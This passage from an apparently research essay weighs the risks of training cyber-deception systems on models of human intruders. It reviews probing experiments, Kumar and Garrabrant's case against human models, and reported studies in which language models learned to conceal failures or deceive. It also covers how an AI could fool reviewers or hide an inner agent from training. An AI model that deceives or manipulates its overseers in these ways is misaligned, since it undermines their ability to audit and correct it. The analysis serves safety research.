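$$P(\text{takes it for a decoy}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h + c)}}.$$

The experimenter leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only the probe's weights $v$ and constant $c$, using examples with known answers. If the probe then works on new examples, the network's internal numbers contain information about the belief.

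Rabinowitz and colleagues trained their agents to report where they believed each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behavior. ToMnet learned that agents with a narrower field of view were more often wrong. However, this training changed ToMnet, so the result shows that it could learn to report beliefs, not that it had already represented them. The agents' reports also had no influence on their actions, and both came from the same memory.

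Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, start from the view that a network can predict behavior accurately without representing the mental states behind it. They therefore built a network, BDIBottleneck, with separate parts for beliefs and desires. It predicts which of 24 places, such as classrooms, restaurants and gyms, a simulated pedestrian is heading to. All are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed.

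BDIBottleneck uses a pedestrian's past walks to estimate how much they like each place and which places they think are open. A final part of the network then predicts the destination from those estimates and the current walk so far. That part doesn't receive the past walks, so they can affect its prediction only through the estimates of belief and desire. During training, the researchers gave the network the correct beliefs and desires as well as the destinations, which a defender with real intrusion logs couldn't do.

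The network estimated desires fairly well but had trouble with beliefs. It correctly classified 76.1% of places as believed open or believed closed. A program that always answered "open" would have been right about 86.5% of the time, because pedestrians believed only about 13.5% of places to be closed.

Doering and colleagues recommend a better measure, called F1, which looks only at false beliefs. It combines the share of the network's "closed" answers that are correct (precision) with the share of believed-closed places that it finds (recall):

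$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The network scored 33.3%. Doering and colleagues take this as evidence that it could detect false beliefs, because always answering "open" scores zero. But that baseline is very easy to beat. Always answering "closed" has a precision of 13.5% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of about 24%.

A program could score even higher without looking at the pedestrian by always naming the nine places that are believed closed in at least two of the eight belief patterns used in training. If the patterns are equally common, the program is right about 20 of every 72 places it names and finds 20 of every 26 false beliefs, for an F1 of about 41%, which is higher than the network's. The network may therefore have learned little more than which places pedestrians in general tend to think are closed.

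Later runs scored 39% on familiar patterns, still no better than the fixed list. When Doering and colleagues added patterns with many more false beliefs, the score rose to 52%, though always answering "closed" would score 46% there. They say the scores were low largely because false beliefs were rare in the original data. That may be right, but a defender would often face the same difficulty, since most of what intruders believe about a network is true.

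### Changing a belief inside a network

A successful probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test for use by changing that information inside the network and seeing if the prediction changes. This is easy in BDIBottleneck because the network represents beliefs and desires in separate parts.

Doering and colleagues first changed desires by replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences, halfway through a walk, with those of someone interested in, for example, food. The probability the network gave to places in the new category rose by an average of 34 percentage points when the researchers wrote the new preferences by hand, and by about 15 points when they used an average of the network's own estimates.

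Changing beliefs had much less effect. For walks toward a place the pedestrian liked, the researchers changed the network's input to indicate that the pedestrian thought the place was closed. The predicted probability of going there fell by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. When the researchers averaged the results for each pedestrian, to avoid counting 30 similar walks as independent evidence, the effect was no longer statistically significant for familiar pedestrians (p = 0.052) but remained so for new ones (p = 0.0006).

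The probability fell, as it should have, but not far enough. It should have reached zero, because pedestrians in the simulation never set out for a place they think is closed. The variable therefore meets the criterion that editing a belief should change predictions coherently only in the weakest sense.

Another check suggests why. Setting every belief to "open" changed the network's predictions slightly, and shuffling the belief estimates changed them only about a tenth as much. This would be expected if the estimates were nearly the same for everyone, as they would be if the network had mostly learned which places are generally unpopular.

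The researchers also compared the edited network with the simulator. They gave a simulated pedestrian the edited belief or desire, let it choose a new destination, and checked whether the network's top prediction matched. The two matched in 9 to 22% of cases after a change of desire and in 6 to 9% after a change of belief. The correct destination was among the network's top five predictions in 33 to 47% of cases overall, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

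Calling a variable "belief" in a network diagram is no better evidence that it represents a belief than calling it that in a formula, even when the network has learned the variable from correct labels. In BDIBottleneck, the name "desire" comes much closer to describing what the variables represent.

### Whether beliefs improve predictions

If tracking beliefs greatly improved predictions, training on behavior would strongly push any network to learn to track them. The evidence from simulations is mixed.

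Doering and colleagues trained a version of BDIBottleneck without the part that estimates beliefs, and its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the full version's. Removing the part that estimates desires reduced accuracy much more. The comparison covered only the eight patterns of belief that appeared in training, so it doesn't show that beliefs are useless for prediction in general. A network can learn the typical consequences of familiar beliefs without representing the beliefs separately. Representing them separately should help most with new patterns, because the network could combine a new belief with preferences it had already learned.

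For new patterns, Doering and colleagues compared BDIBottleneck with a second network that had the same training on beliefs and desires but could also use the pedestrian's past walks directly when predicting the destination. After a complete walk, BDIBottleneck predicted the right destination in 51.9% of cases and the second network in 43.6%. This result is encouraging for designs that force predictions through beliefs and desires, but it doesn't isolate the value of beliefs, because both networks estimated them.

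The advantage was also unstable. When the researchers trained each network from five random starting points and tested them on familiar patterns, the second network did better, with 25.3% against 19.6%.

A much simpler program had no variable for which places a pedestrian thought were closed. It only counted past destinations and calculated which destination would make the current route close to the shortest path. On complete walks with new belief patterns, it was right in 94.4% of cases. Halfway through a walk, it was about as accurate as BDIBottleneck, at 34%. An observer who knows how pedestrians move can evidently predict them well in this simulation without modeling their beliefs.

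This is partly because the pedestrian's route already reflects the belief. If someone thinks the nearest restaurant is closed, an observer can see them walking toward another one. Likewise, an intruder who has begun copying a file has already shown that they trusted it. Beliefs are more useful for predicting an action before it begins.

*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (Bianco, Rigato and colleagues, 2024) tested a situation in which beliefs should matter more. Actors searched a grid for a target that looked identical to three other objects and was visible only from nearby. Unlike the agents that reported beliefs to ToMnet, these actors chose their moves using an explicit estimate of where the target might be, so their beliefs guided their behavior. One network learned to predict an actor's target and next moves, and another learned to predict the actor's belief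 as well.

Learning about beliefs raised accuracy by at most 1.89 percentage points over the whole test, from 67.57% to 69.45%. But in many of these cases the actor could see the target, so its belief was correct. When the target was out of sight, the largest gain was about 7 points, from 51.11% to 58.17%. An average over all cases can therefore greatly understate how much tracking beliefs helps when the actor can't see the target.

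Bianco and colleagues found that the gain over the whole test peaked with a moderate amount of training data, 750 observed searches, and shrank when the networks were trained on thousands. They suggest that learning about beliefs first keeps a network from memorizing chance patterns in its data, but becomes redundant with more data. Similarly, in the results on human gambling that Ho and Griffiths review, psychological theory helps most when data is scarce.

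The gain from belief training may have shrunk because, with enough searches, the network without it learned to track the actor's belief by itself. Or that network may have learned so many particular situations that it no longer needed to track belief. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because either would make the extra training redundant, but probing the network that received no belief training could.

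### Networks fitted to human choices

The agents in these experiments were programs, and a network might represent people differently. Centaur is a language model further trained on Psych-101, a large collection of people's results in psychology experiments. Its developers present it as a step toward a unified model of human cognition because it predicts human behavior in many kinds of tasks.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur's approach confuses behavior with cognition. It says Centaur is heading toward a unified model of behavior "*sans* cognition" because it proposes no mechanism by which people arrive at their choices. The paper adds that the same method could in principle fit data from any kind of behavior, including data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly objects that matching outputs can't establish whether a system goes through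 a cognitive process, and criticizes Centaur's developers for assuming without argument that the match is enough.

Both objections resemble Block's argument about the conversation machine and are convincing, but they don't establish that Centaur contains nothing corresponding to people's beliefs and goals. A method flexible enough to fit any behavior might still learn something about what drives people when it is fitted to their behavior. ToMnet's method was equally general, and it learned to separate agents by their favorite objects.

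The critics and a defender also want different things from a model. A psychologist who asks whether Centaur is a model of cognition wants it to explain how people think. An attacker model could fail completely at that and still contain a variable that tracks what an intruder believes, just as people routinely attribute beliefs to each other without a theory of how the brain works.

Ho and Griffiths describe a way to find out what a network has learned about people without examining its internals. Agrawal and colleagues trained a network on the Moral Machine dataset to predict more than 10 million human decisions about whom an autonomous car should hit when it can't avoid a collision. They then compared the network with a simple, readable model. Wherever the network predicted better, they looked for what the simple model was missing and added it, until the two performed about equally well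 and the additions described what the network had learned.

A defender could apply this method to an attacker model. The simple model might start with the popularity of file names. If it predicted less accurately than the network in sessions where files had moved, but did as well once the defender added where each intruder had last seen them, the network would probably be using that information too. The method can't show in what form the network stores the information, but it takes little effort and works even when a supplier won't let the defender see inside the network.

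### A test for an attacker model

These experiments suggest a test that a defender could run on any network that predicts intruders' behavior. The first step is the false-belief test with the payroll files. The defender moves the files from server A to server B after an intruder has listed them, then compares the model's prediction of where the intruder will go next with where the intruder actually goes.

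The model's input needs to include the file's move, because a model given only what the intruder has seen could succeed too easily. ToMnet's result was informative because the network's input included the whole maze. Ideally, the defender would also train a copy of the model only on sessions in which no file moved, since that copy couldn't have learned a special rule about moved files.

Moving the files without the intruder's knowledge isn't a sufficient test, because a model that ignores file locations will also predict that the intruder's behavior stays the same. The defender also needs sessions in which the intruder lists the files again after the move, and sessions in which the files stay on server A but the intruder reads a false notice that they are now on server B. The false notice separates the intruder's belief from a record of what they last saw, because an intruder who trusts it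 will go to server B without ever having seen the files there.

The table shows where models that rely on different information would send an intruder who wants the files.

| The model relies on | Files moved to B, unseen | Files moved to B, intruder lists them there | Files still on A, false notice says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How popular each server's name is | No change | No change | No change |
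| Where the files really are | B | B | A |
| Where the intruder last saw the files | A | B | A |
| Where the intruder believes the files are | A | B | B |

Real models will probably produce mixed results, as ToMnet did with distant swaps. After a move that the intruder couldn't have seen, a model might raise the probability that the intruder goes to server B from 10% to 25%. Its prediction would then depend partly on information the intruder doesn't have, and the size of the increase would measure how much.

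To distinguish a goal from a habit, the defender should also include intruders who have already copied the files. If the model still predicts that they will return, it may have learned only that intruders habitually revisit servers.

The defender then trains a probe to predict, from the model's internal activations, which server the intruder believes the files are on. The probe has to be tested on sessions in which the intruder is mistaken, because only then do the believed and true locations differ. If files move unseen in 10% of sessions and the intruder is right in all the others, a probe that actually reads the *true* location will seem to read the belief with 90% accuracy, but it will be wrong every time the intruder is mistaken.

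The defender should also compare the probe's accuracy with three baselines. The first is the best guess that ignores the individual intruder, such as the server where most intruders think the files are. Comparison with a weaker baseline can mislead, as the nine-place list that outscores BDIBottleneck shows. The second is the same probe trained on a copy of the network with random, untrained weights. If the probe is 85% accurate there and 87% accurate on the trained network, the information was mostly available in the input and training added very little. The third is the same probe trained on random answers. If it can learn those just as well, it is powerful enough to memorize sessions, and its success is not evidence about the network.

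If the probe works, its weights $v$ suggest which direction in the network's internal numbers corresponds to the belief. The defender can then push the numbers in that direction,

$$h' = h + a v,$$

where $a$ sets the size of the push, and let the network finish its prediction. Pushing the belief from server A to server B should make the model predict that an intruder who wants the files will go to B. It should have no such effect for an intruder who wants something else.

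A stricter test is possible if the model predicts the servers' replies as well as the intruder's commands. The edit should change which server the model predicts the intruder will search, but not what it predicts the intruder will find there. If the files are really on A, the model should now predict that the intruder goes to B and gets an error message. If it instead predicts that the intruder finds the files on B, the defender has edited the model's representation of the network rather than of the intruder's belief. An edit of the same size in a random direction should produce neither result.

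A network could pass the prediction test but fail the last step. It might store the belief in several places, so that changing one has little effect, or in a form that a simple probe can't read. Nobody could see any structure in ToMnet's eight-number summary at first, which shows that structure can be missed. So a clear success would be stronger evidence than a clear failure.

The hardest part of training a probe is getting the correct answers for it to learn. With a simulated attacker, the defender can read them from the attacker's memory. With people, the experimenter has to either infer them from what each person saw or ask directly, and asking where the files are could make someone suspicious. GAMBiT's records of human participants might provide some of these answers, if they include enough about what each person had seen or thought. The Tularosa study offers a cruder kind of answer,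 which is whether the experimenters had warned each participant about deception.

Public honeypots would yield human examples slowly. Valeros and colleagues recorded fewer than 200 interactive sessions, and a defender would have to move a file at the right moment in each. Paid red teams would be more practical, though their beliefs about a network may differ from those of criminals.

None of the experiments on ToMnet, BDIBottleneck, Bianco's networks or Centaur used data from intruders. They support the steps of the test to different degrees. Networks have successfully predicted the behavior of mistaken agents in simple mazes, and editing goals has worked in a simulated town. Editing a belief that a network learned has so far moved its predictions by only a couple of percentage points, in a simulation where the correct change was zero.

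## What excluding human models is meant to prevent, and which attacker models bring it back

The reasons for excluding human models concern what a system could do with its knowledge of people, so finding a belief inside an attacker model doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. Some reasons apply to any system with enough information about human behavior, in whatever form, while others apply only if the system simulates something like a person. Kumar and Garrabrant put their reasons under four headings, but the heading on bugs covers three separate problems, so there are six reasons to check.

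### Dangers that need only information

Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly that human models could make audits less reliable. They imagine an AGI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its developers aren't sure it is safe, so they first test it on made-up cities and review the designs. If the system models transit but not people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also models what people approve of, the design may look good only because the system has fitted it to the reviewers. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material.

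For example, suppose that 20% of a system's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The share of approved designs that are good is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 69\%.$$

If the system learns to make bad designs look better, so that reviewers approve 60% of them, the share falls to 27%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

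This danger requires information about the reviewers' judgment. A program that tunes decoys usually gets its score from intruders' actions, so no reviewer's opinion affects the tuning. Reviewers can still influence the program from outside because, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge, developers who keep rejecting and repairing flawed versions of any system will tend to end up with a version that fools them. They think this pressure is weaker than pressure during training because it acts less often. A decoy tuner might respond to thousands of intruders and face only a handful of reviews, so most of the pressure on it is to deceive intruders.

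Manipulation is the second danger. A good psychological model makes it easier for a system to hide its activity or to exploit the mistakes its overseers are likely to make. Kumar and Garrabrant write that modeling humans is "very close to human manipulation in design space". Decoy software is closer still, because it is designed to mislead people, so an ordinary bug could direct the deception at the wrong people. Suppose the program gets a point whenever anyone opens a decoy, and in one month the network has 1,000 employees and ten intruders. The program would learn to choose names that tempt employees, because a name that tempts 2% of employees and no intruders earns 20 points, while one that tempts 65% of intruders and no employees earns six or seven.

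A bug could also give the system the wrong values. Kumar and Garrabrant's example is a reversed sign in the quantity the system maximizes. They would prefer the reversed goal to be about something abstract, such as solving puzzles, rather than what people want. If a program that counts openings has its sign reversed, it shows the least popular file name and catches fewer intruders. A defense that plans around an explicit estimate of the thief's goals could do more harm, because it would choose actions that help the thief. The help would be limited if the defense could only name fake files, but could be substantial if it could move real ones.

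If a system accurately represents its owners' values and acts to protect them, other people can try to control it by threatening what the owners value. An attacker model mainly represents what attackers want, which doesn't help anyone threaten the defender. The danger comes from any part of the defense that weighs the company's losses and can make concessions. For instance, an intruder might threaten to publish the payroll files unless the program leaves the intruder connected.

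### Dangers that need something like a person

The other two reasons depend more on what happens inside the system. Some computations might produce beings that feel pleasure or pain, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating them "mind crime". Kumar and Garrabrant think mind crime is more likely in a system that models people, because its models might share whatever makes people matter morally.

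A record that 12 of 40 intruders opened a file clearly doesn't suffer, but it is harder to be sure about a detailed simulation of a frightened beginner. The number of simulations also matters, because a defense might train against a simulated attacker millions of times, trying to make the attacker fail each time. This would be a serious problem if the attacker could suffer at all. None of the experiments on attacker models tested whether the models could suffer.

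The last danger is that the system produces unexpected agents. To predict someone who reasons about how to reach a goal, a system may have to search through possible reasoners, and it might settle on one that pursues its own goal. Kumar and Garrabrant think modeling human preferences increases this risk only slightly. Hubinger suggests that modeling an agent makes a system more likely to become agent-like. He doubts that modeling and optimizing can be cleanly separated, because answering "What is the best action for this agent?" seems to require searching for the best action.

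Models with explicit beliefs and goals carry out this search. In Shinde and colleagues' honeypot, for example, the defender's model computes the best plan for each possible attacker. But the designers built in that search deliberately and know what goal it serves. An unexpected agent is a greater concern in a large network that nobody designed to contain one.

### Does fooling intruders help to fool overseers?

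The risks of manipulation and less independent audits become serious if a system can use what it has learned about intruders against the people who supervise it. No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether a system can do this.

Much of what makes a decoy work on intruders probably wouldn't work on an overseer. The name "payroll-backup" attracts intruders who want to steal payroll records, which an overseer doesn't want to do. The overseer also knows which servers are fake and has time to check. Other facts about intruders are more general. The red team blamed its own typing and tools when attacks failed, and an overseer who sees something odd in a log might similarly blame a faulty sensor before suspecting the software. A system that had learned to make its actions look like ordinary faults could use this to deceive either group.

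Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule argue in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) that whether deception can transfer depends on how it works, not on the setting in which researchers develop it. They rely on a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games and cybersecurity, which found that techniques for low-stakes settings share training methods and objectives with techniques that could be used for fraud or disinformation. This is good evidence that a person could adapt a technique for a new purpose, but it doesn't show that a system trained to fool one audience becomes better at fooling another.

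One of Starace and colleagues' own cases, a program for games in which some players hide their role, is a counterexample. The program predicts how each possible move would change the other players' beliefs, then chooses one that helps it without revealing its role. This is an explicit model of other minds, and its purpose is deception. The researchers still give it the lowest of their four risk levels, because it only works with a fixed set of players and a short list of possible moves.

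The closest measurements come from language models. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained a small model on three games in which a few players must stay hidden while the majority tries to find them. The model first imitated winning players, then learned from its own wins and losses against one larger model. The table shows its win rate before and after this second stage in the three training games and three new ones.

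| Role and opponent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden side, against the training opponent | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side, against a new opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Majority side, against the training opponent | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority side, against a new opponent | 40.8% | 57.2% |

The model's learned methods for finding hidden players also worked against a new opponent, but its learned methods for deceiving did not. He and colleagues suggest that its deception had adapted to the opponent it trained with. Each figure comes from 360 games, so the test could have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

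However, the model's style of deception did carry over to a different situation. In the games, it learned to tell fewer plain lies and to cast suspicion more often on players it knew were innocent, which is harder to disprove. The researchers then tested it as an assistant with a reason to conceal bad news. After the longest training, it told outright lies in 31% of conversations, down from 47%, but it concealed things or gave evasive answers in 45%, up from 27%. The share of truthful conversations hardly changed. This shift may well make the model harder to oversee, since it is easier to check a false statement against a log than to notice an omission.

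All the players in these games were language models, so the results are weak evidence about human overseers. They do suggest that a model's skill at deceiving can transfer separately from its habits of deceiving. *Four Bridges* (2026) offers indirect evidence about habits. It describes a game in which every leading model tested deceived without being told to, at rates from 6% to 100%. Two methods that researchers had developed to make models report more honestly on themselves also reduced deception in this game. If the same methods work in both settings, the deception may have a common cause.

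According to *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), mixing 1% of harmful examples into a language model's training data was enough to make it dishonest in other situations. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports that dishonesty spread from subjects such as coding and medicine to unrelated, high-stakes ones, and that models became less honest when trained on responses that biased users preferred. Training a language model to write convincing decoys means training it to write falsehoods. The effect might be smaller if the model can tell that the falsehoods serve a legitimate defense, but neither work tested training on decoys.

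A direct test would not be hard to run. A defender could train one copy of a language model to keep intruders in a honeypot and another to imitate an ordinary server for a system administrator. Both copies would then attempt a task they were bound to fail and report on it to an overseer who didn't know which copy was which. If the honeypot copy concealed the failure more often or more successfully, its training on intruders would have carried over to its dealings with the overseer.

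### Must an imitator contain an agent?

Training a model to predict intruders' next actions is a form of imitation learning. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even very advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has gained control over all of humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation, and training favors accurate ones. They also reply to six arguments, most of which claim that a goal-seeking part of an imitator could take control of its behavior.

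Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that good prediction requires deciding what to think about. The part of the system that makes these decisions would have accurate prediction as its goal, and might try to seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's decisions have only ever affected the computation around it. The simplest explanation is that their effects stop there, so the part would have no reason to think it could act on the outside world.

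Yudkowsky also argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate a person making plans must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator can contain a plan without carrying it out. If an attacker model predicts that an intruder will copy the payroll files and then delete the log, that prediction is text in the computer's memory. It becomes an attack only if something enters those commands on a real machine.

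David Krueger, another AI safety researcher, raised the possibility that "pursue the goal perfectly" is a simpler description than "pursue the goal as a human would", so an imitator might learn to pursue the goal perfectly. Cohen and Hutter answer that human behavior is easy to tell apart from perfect behavior. For instance, a log full of mistyped commands would be strong evidence against the simpler description.

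Cohen and Hutter have the most trouble with an argument from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. It says that a system might contain an agent that predicts well during training only so that training will leave it unchanged, and that pursues its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that the system would still need a part that works out what a human would do, and that during training the agent would only approve that part's answer every time. A fixed "yes" would do just as well, so further training should gradually remove the agent. They admit that this reply is not decisive, because it depends on how the network is built. For example, the argument becomes more complicated if the same weights serve both the agent and the imitation.

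These replies make a hidden agent in an attacker model seem unlikely, but they are less reassuring about intruders than about people in general. A good imitation of a thief will break into a company's network, even though an imitation of an ordinary office worker won't. Cohen and Hutter's reply to the writer Gwern Branwen has the same problem. Branwen imagined a language model continuing a story in which an AI takes over the world, and they replied that no human author could put a working plan for this into the story. But human authors have published many working plans for breaking into computers, and a language model that plays a hacker can use them.

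Cohen and Hutter also limit their claim to imitation. They consider systems that learn to plan over the long term for rewards much more dangerous. A network that predicts the next command in a log is the safer kind of system, but training it to prolong sessions brings it closer to the more dangerous kind.

### Six models and six dangers

The table applies the six reasons to the main kinds of attacker model. "Large sequence model" means a network trained only on intrusion logs, and "language-model attacker" means a general language model that plays the intruder. Entries marked with an asterisk have some experimental support, and the rest are based on argument.

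| Attacker model | Less independent audits | Manipulation | Wrong values | Threats | Beings that matter morally | Unexpected agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count table | No | Hardly | Hardly | No | No | No |
| Reward-tuned decoy | Only if overseers' approval counts as reward | Yes, but only through the decoys it is given | Hardly | No | No | No |
| Latent-type model | No | Slightly | Hardly | No | No | No |
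| Explicit belief-desire model | Slightly | Yes, within its task* | Yes, if it guides the defense | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Large sequence model | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | No | Unlikely | Disputed |
| Language-model attacker | Likely* | Likely* | Possibly | Possibly | Disputed | Disputed |

The evidence for the belief-desire model comes from Shinde and colleagues' trials, in which planning around attackers' beliefs kept the attackers busy longer. Those attackers were simulated, so the trials don't show how well the method would manipulate people. The evidence for language models comes from the experiments on deception and honesty, none of which involved decoys.

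The entries don't closely match how much mental structure each model has. A reward-tuned decoy has no variable for belief, but its tuning directly favors misleading behavior. A latent-type model comes closer to describing a mind, but nothing in the model by itself favors such behavior. The range of things a model can do seems to matter more. A language model can write to an overseer, invent an excuse and respond to a threat, while a belief-desire model with three possible goals can do none of these, however explicitly it represents beliefs.

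The large sequence model is the hardest to classify. ToMnet learned to predict some mistaken behavior without labels for belief, so a network trained on logs might also learn how people make mistakes. But it outputs only a list of probable commands, so it can't mislead anyone until a designer connects it to something that acts.

### What exclusion does to oversight

By the time Garrabrant debated the proposal in 2021 with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant's main reason for excluding human models had changed. He thought an inspector could learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. He was much less hopeful about telling whether a system was modeling people to help them or to manipulate them. On this view, an inspector could check whether a system obeyed a rule against all thought about people.

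This reason counts heavily against decoy software. A system that tunes decoys for human intruders is already on the wrong side of Garrabrant's line, and its approved purpose is to mislead. An inspector who finds it calculating how to make a person believe something false learns nothing about whether it is safe without also finding out who that person is.

Shah agreed that modeling people and manipulating them are closely related, but thought that excluding human models gives up too much. People can judge a system by its results alone or also by its reasoning. Judging the reasoning could catch dangerous plans before the system acts on them, but it also teaches the system about its judges. A strict ban on human models would therefore rule out this kind of oversight, which Shah thought was more promising than exclusion.

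He also argued that the task mostly determines how much a system learns about people. Using made-up figures for illustration, he guessed that judging a system's reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a sales or marketing system only 1% more. Tuning decoys for human intruders is much more like marketing than physics. On this view, a defender who stops overseeing a decoy tuner's reasoning loses a safeguard but removes very little information about people.

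The 1% still matters because it is about the overseers. Intrusion logs might teach the system a lot about thieves but almost nothing about the security team. Feedback on its reasoning would teach it what the team notices and what it lets pass, and that knowledge makes audits less independent. A compromise is to have people inspect the system's reasoning but keep their verdicts out of its training. They could then discard a bad version but not correct it step by step, and repeatedly discarding versions would bring back the weaker outside pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant describe.

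Neither Garrabrant nor Shah was confident that powerful systems without human models would succeed. Garrabrant defended the idea partly because its risks differ from those of other approaches and few people were studying it. Shah added that the exclusion might not last, because a system far more capable than people could have reasons to learn about them and could do so quickly.

### Design options and what they cost

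A defender's most direct option is to train the system only against software attackers and keep out all records of human behavior. This would lower the risk from most of the dangers, but the system might be poor at catching people. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that modeling humans may be the best way to perform well at some tasks, and attracting human intruders is an obvious candidate.

The defender could use a narrower restriction that allows intrusion logs but withholds everything about the overseers, such as staff emails, reviewers' notes and past decisions to approve or reject a decoy. This protects the independence of audits while still giving the system information about intruders. But the system then can't learn from analysts' corrections. The restriction also helps little if the system is a language model, which has already been trained on a lot of text about how people supervise and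 audit each other.

Small models are safer because they contain so little, but attackers can exploit their simplicity. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) studies opponents who mislead a learner that only counts past actions. It defines a "deception bonus" as how much more an opponent can gain by misleading the learner than by sticking to the best fixed strategy. Finding the best deception can be extremely hard, but the paper gives exact methods for cases with few actions or a short memory, which probably include small decoy tuners.

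An attacker could easily mislead the program that rotates three file names. The program has recorded that 26 of 40 intruders opened the payroll file and 12 of 40 opened "notes.txt". If an attacker sends a script that encounters the payroll file 47 times and never opens it, the file's open rate falls to 26 out of 87, just under the 0.30 for "notes.txt". The program then switches to "notes.txt", which real intruders open less than half as often. A model that could identify the 47 visits as one attacker's trick would be harder to mislead, but it would also be a step closer to modeling what the attacker is trying to do.

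A defender who plays an equilibrium strategy needs no data on human behavior, but may pay for far too many decoys if the assumed payoffs are wrong and can't exploit people's predictable mistakes.

A defender with a powerful general AI system could keep the attacker model separate from it. The attacker model would choose a decoy from a fixed list, and the general system would have no access to the logs or the attacker model's internals. The defender could then apply Garrabrant's rule to the general system again, because any sign that it was reasoning about intruders would be a warning.

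The separation would be imperfect if the general system could see which decoys the model chose. Each choice from a list of 16 names carries up to four bits, so 1,000 choices could reveal up to 4,000 bits about what attracts intruders. The defender can prevent this by hiding the choices too, but then the general system can't help investigate a break-in that involves a decoy. Separation still looks like the best compromise for a defender who needs both a capable general system and decoys that work on people, because the part that learns about intruders can stay small.

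Finally, people could design the decoys and leave software only to install them and record what happens. The knowledge of how to fool intruders would then stay with people, who already have it. This option is slow, a serious drawback when decoys need constant adjustment. An attacker as fast as the agent that Amazon's decoy caught would leave a human designer little time to respond. Researchers are also pushing for more automation, not less. *SoK* argues that the true potential of combining honeypots with language models lies in autonomous deception systems that improve themselves, as a response to intelligent automated attackers.
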